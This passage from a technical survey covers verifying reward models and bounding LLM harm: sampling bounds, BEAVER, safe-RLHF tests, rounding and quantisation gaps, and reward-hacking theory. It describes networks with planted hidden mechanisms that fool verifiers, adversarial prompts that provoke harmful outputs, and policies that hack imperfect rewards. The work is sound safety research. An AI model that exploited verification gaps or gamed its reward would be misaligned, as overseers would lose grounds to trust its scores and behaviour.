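A developer can also train a small network, the student, to imitate the reward model, and then verify the student. In the running example, a plausible student is

r̂ = 2·ReLU(h − v)

This network is monotone in v and gives serious violations (v at least 0.8) a score of at most 0.4, but r has neither property.

A proof about the student covers the original model only if someone also proves a limit on the gap between them. Here the gap is ReLU(h + v − 1), which never exceeds 1, so r can't exceed 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for serious violations. The true maximum is 1.2. A proof that the student is monotonic doesn't carry over to the original model. Testing can make the gap look small, because it averages only 0.17 over the square but reaches 1 at (1, 1). For a real reward model, proving a limit on the gap would mean bounding the large network's output over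 the whole input set, which is the problem distillation was meant to avoid.

The developer could instead discard the large model and train the policy on the student's scores. The proof would then cover the scores the policy receives, but the policy would also learn from the student's errors. The student must be small enough to verify, and it needs numbers as inputs. If a large language model supplies those numbers as an embedding, the proof does not cover that model, just as the proofs in safeNLP do not cover Sentence-BERT.

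### Training for verifiability

Training can also make the network itself easier to verify, usually by penalising loose bounds along with wrong answers. The proof then covers the entire network that people will use, not a substitute. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. Their designers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, to prove that small changes to the pixels can't alter the classification.

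| Dataset and permitted change | Width | Correct | Correct and proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

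Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. Together they used about 35 days of computing time. Without their results, it is impossible to say which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard network withstands the changes on between 66% and 73% of images and the wide one on between 60% and 75%, depending on how the unfinished checks would have turned out.

The verifier rarely timed out on the networks trained to withstand larger changes, but those networks classified only 57% of images correctly. A reward model that lost that much accuracy would give the policy many wrong scores, even if a developer could prove a lot about it. Each proof also covers only changes to one image, so a new image needs a new proof.

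Transformers may lose more accuracy than other networks under a Lipschitz bound. The language model that Newhouse and colleagues trained with a bound below 10 had about half the accuracy of an ordinary one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such bounds force a transformer to spread its attention too evenly for the many tasks that require it to focus on a few tokens. Scoring responses is probably one of those tasks, since a single "not" can determine whether medical advice is safe.

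## Probability bounds where exhaustive proof is out of reach

A developer who can't prove that a large network never fails may still be able to bound how often it fails. Some of these bounds are certain, while others come from a random sample and hold only with a stated confidence. The table compares both kinds with an ordinary proof on the running example, with h and v drawn uniformly from the square.

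| Guarantee | In the running example | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain for every input | r never exceeds 2 | nothing |
| Certain bounds on a probability | a random response scores above 1.5 with a probability between 4% and 5% | responses that follow a different distribution |
| Bounds from a sample | 141 of 3,000 random responses scored above 1.5, so the probability is between about 4.0% and 5.5%, at 95% confidence | a different distribution, or an unlucky sample, which up to 5% of such tests will draw |

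The true probability is 4.7%, the area of the region that scores above 1.5.

### No failures in 3,000 samples

Sampling works for a network of any size. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 responses independently from the policy before training against the reward model begins. Annotators look for harmful responses to which the reward model gave a high score, and they find none. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5% when

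p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so the failure rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. The 95% describes the test: if the failure rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean result would occur at most about one time in twenty.

Unlike a verifier, this test doesn't need a formula for harm, because annotators judge what is harmful. But the bound is weak for rare failures. At a million responses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, and proving a rate below one in a million would take 3 million samples without a failure.

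Testing one response per request can miss rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the likeliest next token, a learned judge rated its answers harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random responses per request, the judge had found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these ratings may be the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

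To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal values. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

This method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. The estimate is right on average but has no proved margin of error. The same study also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a bound for one wording may not hold for another.

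### BEAVER's tree of partial responses

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a program can find the exact probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues first posted in December 2025, uses this to compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a yes-or-no test.

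Their example is a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. A command fails the test if it contains rm (which deletes files), chmod (which changes permissions) or the location of the password file. BEAVER builds a tree of possible beginnings and always extends the most probable one:

```
ls                   0.60    extended
    ls -la           0.36    extended
        ls -la, end  0.30    passes
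        ls -la .     0.06    open
    ls, end          0.18    passes
    ls -R            0.06    open
echo                 0.15    extended
    echo ~           0.10    extended
        echo ~, end  0.10    passes
    echo, end        0.05    open
rm                   0.12    fails
chmod                0.05    fails
cat                  0.05    open
(empty response)     0.03    open
```

A command that contains rm fails however it continues, so there is no need to extend it. The search stops here because the user chose a tolerance of 0.08 and every open entry is below that. The probability of passing then has these bounds:

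```
lower bound = 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58
upper bound = 1 − 0.12 − 0.05    = 0.83
```

These bounds are valid because all the responses that continue an open beginning have, in total, the same probability as the beginning. BEAVER computes the lower bound as if they all fail and the upper bound as if they all pass. Extending a beginning divides its probability among its continuations, so neither bound changes until a verdict moves one of them inwards. The user can therefore stop at any time and still have valid bounds. Real vocabularies are too large for BEAVER to keep every continuation, so it drops the least likely ones and counts them as passing in the upper bound.

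BEAVER applies branch and bound to responses. It only runs the model on particular texts and reads off the probabilities, so it doesn't have to bound softmax or attention over a region of inputs. A model with 70 billion parameters makes each run slower but doesn't loosen the bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the method reaches any given tolerance in the fewest runs if it always extends the most probable partial response first.

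The experiments covered five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a bad answer, and responses were limited to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt is "risky" if the upper bound on the probability of passing is below 90%, "safe" if the lower bound is above 90%, and "open" otherwise.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
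|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The third task tested whether models would reveal email addresses from a leaked collection, and between 145 and 162 prompts were risky for each model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes on the two tasks in the table. Adding up the probabilities of randomly sampled responses also gives bounds that are certain to hold, but much less efficiently than BEAVER. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the model runs.

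A model can fail almost one time in ten and still count as "safe" here. Between 40% and 54% of the code prompts remained undecided. Good behaviour can be hard to certify because a refusal has many possible phrasings, each too improbable for BEAVER to examine. Making the tolerance ten times smaller takes five to seven times as many runs.

Restricting the model to its most likely tokens helps more. One such setting reduced the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B from 144 to 9, but the resulting bounds apply only when people run the model with that setting. Even with identical settings, two runs classified 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts differently because the computed probabilities varied slightly.

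Each pair of bounds covers only one prompt, so Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample from a wider distribution. At 95% confidence, at least 14% of the toxicity prompts in that distribution are risky for Qwen3-4B and at least 90% are risky for Gemma-3-12B. The same calculation, applied to the 142 sampled prompts that are safe for Qwen3-4B, shows that at least 41% of the distribution is safe for that model.

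### A reward model as the test

The toxicity test is a learned classifier, Detoxify, with a threshold of 0.5. A reward model could replace it, with a response passing whenever r(x, y) ≥ t for some threshold t. BEAVER would then bound the probability that a specific policy, given a specific prompt, writes a response that this reward model scores at t or higher. The test could be applied only to complete responses, because the last sentence can raise or lower the score.

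Suppose the running example is the reward model, t is 0.7, and BEAVER has examined four responses:

| h | v | Score | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | passes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | fails |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | passes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | passes |
| all other responses | | | 0.1 | open |

The probability that a response passes is certainly between 0.8 and 0.9. But one of the passing responses has the worst possible violation, so the probability of a response without a serious violation is between 0.7 and 0.8. The bounds are correct for the reward model's scores, but any mistakes in those scores carry over to the bounds.

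The same tree can also bound the policy's average score if the score has lower and upper limits. The four responses contribute 1.3 to the average, and the others contribute between 0 and 0.1 · 2 = 0.2, so the average is between 1.3 and 1.5.

### Lower bounds on harm

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues address harms so rare that a small random sample usually contains none. Their program searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful responses the search misses could only increase the total.

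The search can therefore use an unreliable guide without invalidating the proof. Nazeri and colleagues take the average difference between the model's internal features on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. They then extend partial responses that are fairly probable and whose features point in this harmful direction.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and ordinary sampling settings, random sampling found no harmful response, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2%. The search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4.25 × 10^−7. At that rate, if a million people a day sent the prompt, the model would give a harmful answer every two or three days on average. For Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the proved lower bound was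 only 2.3 × 10^−14, while the upper limit from sampling was 26%.

A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove a model unsafe if it exceeds the rate its developer will accept, but it can never prove a model safe. If the search finds no harmful responses, the lower bound is 0, and that bound holds for every model, even one that always gives harmful answers. In the shell example, the failing branches prove that the probability of a forbidden command is at least 0.17. To show that it is at most 0.42, BEAVER also has to add up the probabilities of the responses that pass.

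Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 code prompts, giving both the same budget. BEAVER proved 19 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and 18 for Gemma-3-12B, while the other method proved 12 and 13. However, "risky" again meant a failure rate above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer harms.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

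A statistical guarantee can also be part of the training procedure. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train two models on separate human judgements: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Set aside some prompts for a final test.
2. Train the policy on the other prompts to maximise reward while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold τ.
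3. Generate a response to each test prompt, compute the costs, and accept the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is at most τ. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The upper bound in the last step is

average cost + t · s / √m

where m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Chittepu and colleagues use 4,000 test responses and allow a failure probability of δ = 0.1, which makes t about 1.28. If s were 5, the margin would be 0.10, so with τ = 0 the average cost in the test would have to be −0.10 or lower.

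Their theorem states that the procedure has at most a δ probability of returning a policy whose expected cost exceeds τ. It assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but requires the cost to be bounded. If costs could range from −20 to 20, using it would raise the margin from 0.10 to 0.68. As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, so the proof works only for τ = 0. Subtracting τ from each cost fixes this.

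In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and τ = 0, the procedure never returned an unsafe policy. By the formula for clean samples, 30 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. This bound assumes the trials were independent, but they reused the same data. Every policy passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

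Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with the earlier Safe RLHF, which has no final test, by training Llama3.2-3B once at each of five thresholds. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts and judged those from Chittepu and colleagues' method less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

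The guarantee covers only expected cost as the learned cost model measures it. An average can hide serious failures. If 95% of responses cost −2 and 5% cost 10, the average is −1.4 and the policy passes. The cost model can also be wrong about what is harmful.

The third gap is that Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't fix a zero point, so an arbitrary shift in the costs can decide whether a policy passes. They leave out the extra terms in Safe RLHF's loss that push harmful responses towards high costs and harmless ones towards low costs.

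Retrying also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests ten unsafe policies, each on fresh prompts and each with a 10% chance of passing, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

### When training moves the policy

All these statistical bounds assume that future text comes from the same distribution as the sample. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their guarantee can weaken if users' prompts change. Training a policy against a reward model also changes the distribution.

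Suppose the reward model that passed the test with 3,000 samples gives a score of 1 to the 0.05% of the starting policy's responses that are harmful, and 0.5 to all others. A sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing no harmful responses, and the resulting bound of 0.1% would be correct. If the developer then trains the policy with β = 0.05, each harmful response becomes e^((1 − 0.5)/0.05) = e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Harmful responses then make up 92% of the policy's output.

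If no response is more than W times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the old bound of 0.1% implies that the new policy's failure rate is at most W × 0.1%. With scores between 0 and 1, the earlier cap of e^(1/β) on W applies at the optimum, so for β = 1 the failure rate is at most about 0.27%. When β is below about 0.145, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimised policy's responses. More comparisons from the starting policy may not close this gap. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences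 exactly. Even with unlimited data, training finds the best approximation for the starting policy's responses, and a different approximation may be better for the responses the policy produces later.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model at intervals on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

weight = (new probability of response 1 × new probability of response 2) / (old probability of response 1 × old probability of response 2)

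They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained model's expected loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

Here W is the largest possible weight, R measures how flexible the reward model is, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and N is the number of comparisons. For scores between 0 and 1, C is 1.31. With 3,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.065 · W, so at W = 20 it is about as large as C.

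Weights can grow far beyond 20. If training makes every token of a 100-token response 5% more likely, the response becomes about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of responses that don't appear in the old data, such as the harmful ones that the sample of 3,000 missed.

The final test in High-Confidence Safe RLHF avoids part of this problem because it uses responses from the finished policy, but its cost model was trained on older responses and may score new ones incorrectly. A developer who wants a bound on real failures has to sample responses from the finished policy and have annotators judge them. That bound applies only to the sampled policy, so further training against the reward model requires a new sample and new judgements.

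## From the verified function to the running program

A verifier usually treats a network as a formula computed in exact arithmetic, but the program that scores responses rounds the result of almost every step. Two programs that use the same weights can therefore give the same response different scores, and a property proved for the formula may not hold for either program.

### Rounding and the order of addition

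Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1 it can store only multiples of 1/256, and between 1 and 2 only multiples of 1/128. With so few digits, a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Take two responses in the running example, a serious violation at (0.6, 0.8) and a clean but unhelpful response at (0.202, 0). In exact arithmetic they score 0.4 and 0.404, so the clean response wins. A program working in bfloat16 stores the violation's inputs as 0.6016 and 0.8008, and it can compute h + v − 1 in two ways:

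```
(h + v) − 1:    0.6016 + 0.8008 = 1.4023, rounded to 1.4063    r = 0.4063
h + (v − 1):    0.8008 − 1 = −0.1992, no rounding              r = 0.4023
```

The clean response scores 0.4043 either way, so it loses with the first order and wins with the second.

In practice, the order of addition can depend on what other users are doing. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches and programs for graphics processors split a sum differently for different batch sizes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared a small language model's outputs when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps, the preferred next token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in the more precise float16, and never in float32. A control with identical settings produced no changes in any format.

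Developers can use programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that these programs removed every difference caused by batching. But storing part of the model's working memory in an 8-bit format changed 3.91% of graded outcomes, because a fixed order doesn't prevent rounding.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they always contain every output the deployed program could produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic guarantees only theoretical soundness, because the deployed program still rounds.

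To show how far a running program can diverge from the verified function, they built networks whose behaviour depends on where they run. One contains a unit that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The result is 0 in float32, which can't store 2^24 + 1, and 1 in a 64-bit format. The unit controls a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers, which made a handwritten-digit classifier 98.11% accurate in one format and 0.11% accurate in the other. Other networks depend on the order of addition. On a graphics processor, one got 0.11% of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

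Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification tools, in ten configurations, on four kinds of network.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The tools included β-CROWN, one of the methods α,β-CROWN is built on. No hardware or software tested by Szász and colleagues triggered the hardest version, so that row concerns a possible order that they did not observe.

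A practical guarantee takes more work because it has to cover every order in which the program might add the numbers. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers, and a reward model's head adds thousands. Szász and colleagues prove that adding numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. If the developer knows the exact order and rounding rules, interval bounds that follow them are practically sound. But such a proof applies to only one setup, and an update to the software that runs the model could invalidate it.

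### Certificates that allow for rounding

Someone has to plant hidden mechanisms like these, so they don't show how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested this with a Lipschitz certifier that uses exact fractions and whose code is formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers, it issued false certificates only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard distances, a search found no false certificates for test images.

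Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but such large numbers magnify the rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. A developer who downloads a reward model from an untrusted source can't use a proof in exact arithmetic to rule out this kind of tampering.

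Murray's remedy is to subtract a limit on the rounding error from the margin. An input gets a certificate for distance ε only if

margin − L · ε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0

where E₀ limits the error at the input itself and E₁ limits it at every input within ε. In the running example, the response at (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.7 below a limit of 1.5. If the two errors total at most 0.01, the certified radius shrinks from 0.221 to 0.218. A response whose margin is smaller than the total error gets no certificate, so near-ties remain undecided. The error limit holds for any order of addition, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one order.

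In float32, the share of certified images fell only slightly for handwritten digits, from 95.7% to 95.5%, but it fell from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%.

The method is still far from covering a reward model. It handles only fully connected layers whose activation functions, such as ReLU, add no rounding error, so it excludes attention. It also requires the number of inputs to each layer, multiplied by the format's rounding unit, to be less than 1. In bfloat16 the unit is 1/256, so a layer can have at most 255 inputs, while a reward model's head may have 4,096.

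### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list how many of each tool's answers in the 2026 competition's main track were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Out of 3,373 problems, NeuralSAT had 94 such answers, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN 1. A new tool, Agate, had 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The counts don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, so they don't show how often a tool wrongly declared a network safe.

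Competitions between verification tools can also miss false proofs. For most problems, the organisers learn that a property is false only if some tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for extreme outputs and can report a property as proved when it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. The organisers credited it with 204 proofs and counted 2 errors, so a low error count is weak evidence that a tool is sound. The competition includes some problems designed to expose false proofs, such as those in SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find.

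The organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the property is r ≤ 2 on the square. The input (1.00005, 0) lies just outside the square and scores 2.00015, so a tool could get credit for refuting a property that another tool had correctly proved.

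Since 2026, the input has to meet its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools are not penalised. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the closest cases could come out differently on another machine.

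### Proofs that a small program can check

When a tool answers "proved", it gives the user nothing to inspect, unlike when it returns a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output a proof with that answer.

The verifier Marabou can already do this. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a proof as a tree of cases, with a list of multipliers for each final case. The earlier proof that r ≤ 2 had two cases, depending on the sign of b, the input to the second ReLU. It used three inequalities, and these multipliers are enough to check it:

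| Case | 2p ≤ h − v + 1 | h ≤ 1 | −v ≤ 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b ≥ 0, so q = h + v − 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2p + q ≤ 2 |
| b ≤ 0, so q = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2p + q ≤ 2 |

The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds them up, and confirms that the result rules out r > 2. It also confirms that the two cases cover every value of b. It doesn't have to choose splits or search for multipliers, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. If rounding led the verifier to wrongly dismiss a case, the check of that case fails.

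The drawback is that these proofs can be very long, because each final case needs its own entry and the number of cases can grow exponentially. A method that always produced short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) shortens the proofs by recording only the cases, so the checker must solve a linear program for each one. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for leading verifiers, but it relies on the commercial optimiser Gurobi to solve the linear programs correctly.

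A checker can also have faults. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker uses rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) replaced that checker with one they proved correct in a theorem prover. This is worth the effort because *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) found soundness errors in three proof checkers and five solvers for general logical problems, including the widely used SMT solver Z3.

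Even a correct checker confirms a result only about the network in the file it receives. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that converting a network for a verifier can change details such as padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length. A reward model that takes its features from the last token could then take them from a filler token. TorchLean avoids separate versions by using a single definition of the network, written in Lean, both to run it and to prove things about it. It can also represent float32 rounding explicitly, but its proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

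### Quantised reward models

Developers often quantise a reward model, storing its weights with fewer bits, commonly four, to save memory and computation. The quantised model is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. Suppose the weights of the head in the running example must be multiples of 0.3. The weights 2 and 1 then become 2.1 and 0.9, the score at (1, 0) rises to 2.1, and the proved property r ≤ 2 no longer holds.

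As with a distilled student, a proof carries over only with a proved limit, D, on the gap between the two models' scores. Here the score changes by 0.1p − 0.1q, so D is 0.1, and the original proof shows that the new score can't exceed 2.1. A ranking carries over if its proved margin is greater than 2D, because the two scores being compared can move in opposite directions. Monotonicity doesn't carry over this way even when D is tiny, since a small change can turn a flat stretch into a slight rise.

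Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured how often quantisation changes which of two responses scores higher. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. These are three of their results with four-bit weights:

| Reward model | Quantisation method | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | INT4-RTN | −4.96 | 12.33% |
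| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | −0.03 | 3.99% |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | −0.20 | 1.21% |

For the Llama model, 119 decisions changed, but accuracy hardly moved because 60 correct comparisons became wrong and 59 wrong ones became correct. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the two models were interchangeable.

In every setting, at least 89% of reversals occurred in close comparisons, where the original margin was less than twice the standard deviation of the changes in margin. That standard deviation helps a developer predict which decisions might reverse, but it can't serve as D because it describes typical changes on a sample, not the largest possible change.

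Verifying the quantised network directly avoids the need for D. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this for image networks with integer linear programming, and its basic method is sound and complete. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that this is difficult because rounding turns the straight line of a ReLU into a staircase. Linear programming needs only two cases for an ordinary ReLU, but it becomes extremely inefficient when every step is a separate case.

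A network that computes entirely in whole numbers adds them exactly as long as none grows too large for its format, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested don't have this advantage, because their quantisation methods round only the weights and the rest of the computation still uses floating-point numbers.

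## From the reward model's properties to the trained policy's behaviour

Suppose a developer has proved a property P of a reward model, and the proof also covers the program that computes the scores. The developer might then argue:

1. The reward model has property P.
2. Training optimises the policy against the reward model.
3. So the policy behaves safely.

This conclusion also requires that P cover every response the policy can reach, that P constrain which response scores highest, and that training produce a policy that acts on the reward as intended.

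Each of these can fail while P remains true. For example, a harmful response may lie outside the boxes that a proof covers. In the running example, no serious violation (v at least 0.8) scores above 1.2, but if the policy's only options for some prompt are (0.5, 0.1), which scores 0.8, and (1, 0.8), which scores 1.2, training still favours the violation. Even a correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always on the right, the agent learned to run to the right and not to go after the coin.

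### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when reward hacking is possible at all, meaning when a policy's score can rise while its true reward falls. Let J_model(π) be the average score of a policy π and J_true(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

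J_model(π′) > J_model(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Their main theorem covers any task with finitely many states and actions, which includes writing texts of limited length. It applies to every set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that around some policy, all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities stay within the set. On such a set, two rewards are hackable with only two exceptions:

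- both rewards put all the policies in the same order, or
- one of the rewards gives every policy the same average.

The proof relies on the fact that an average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Take one prompt with n possible responses. If the policy's probabilities change by a small list of amounts d, which must add up to zero, the average score changes by d · R_model and the average true reward by d · R_true. Subtracting a constant from all n rewards doesn't affect these changes, so let a and b be the lists of model and true rewards after subtracting their means. If neither list is all zeros, choose

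d = a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖

With θ as the angle between a and b, this gives

```
change in average score        =  ‖a‖ · (1 − cos θ)
change in average true reward  = −‖b‖ · (1 − cos θ)
```

If θ is not 0, a small step along d raises the score and lowers the true reward. A small enough step stays inside an open set, so the pair is hackable. If θ is 0, the score is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the two rewards order all policies identically. For tasks with several steps, Skalse and colleagues replace the probabilities with visit counts, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state.

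Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies whose score is within a fixed distance of the best achievable score contains an open set. The set of all nearly deterministic policies does too.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a real language model, which has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent contain no open set. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again by comparing gradients, and the central step also works for a network's weights. If some small change to the weights raises the average score and lowers the true reward, the policies before and after the change are a hacking pair. To rule this out, the gradients of the average score and the true reward would have to point the same way at every setting of the weights.

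Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. They call their definition "arguably too strict", because it also counts a pair as hackable when the reward model undervalues some excellent behaviour that training would never have found.

### A model that ranks the best response first

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards (2, 1, 0), and the reward model scores them (2, 0.9, 1). A verifier could prove that the reward model scores the best response at least 1 point above each of the others. Yet a policy that moves from the second response to the third raises its score by 0.1 points and loses 1 point of true reward.

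Whether this matters depends on how often the reference policy writes the best response. Suppose it does so one time in a million, and otherwise writes the second response 80% of the time and the third 20%. The table shows the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0001% | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
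| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 4.3% | 57.0% | 38.7% | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With β = 0.1, optimising the score makes the policy worse than the reference. A weaker penalty would fix this in theory, but the policy is trained on samples. If the best response turns up once in a million samples, nearly every update uses only the other two responses and shifts the policy towards the wrong one.

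A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of (2, 1, 0) and the model scores them (2, 1.5, 0). A policy that writes the first response 60% of the time and the third 40% averages 1.2 on both rewards. Switching to the second response every time raises the score to 1.5 but lowers the true reward to 1. Ruling this out would require the scores to match the true rewards up to scale and a constant, and proving that would again require a formula for the true reward.

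### Restricting the policies

The result is more hopeful if only finitely many policies matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, some other non-constant reward then orders the policies differently and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, for example, and any reward that distinguishes the two either orders them as the true reward does or reverses that order.

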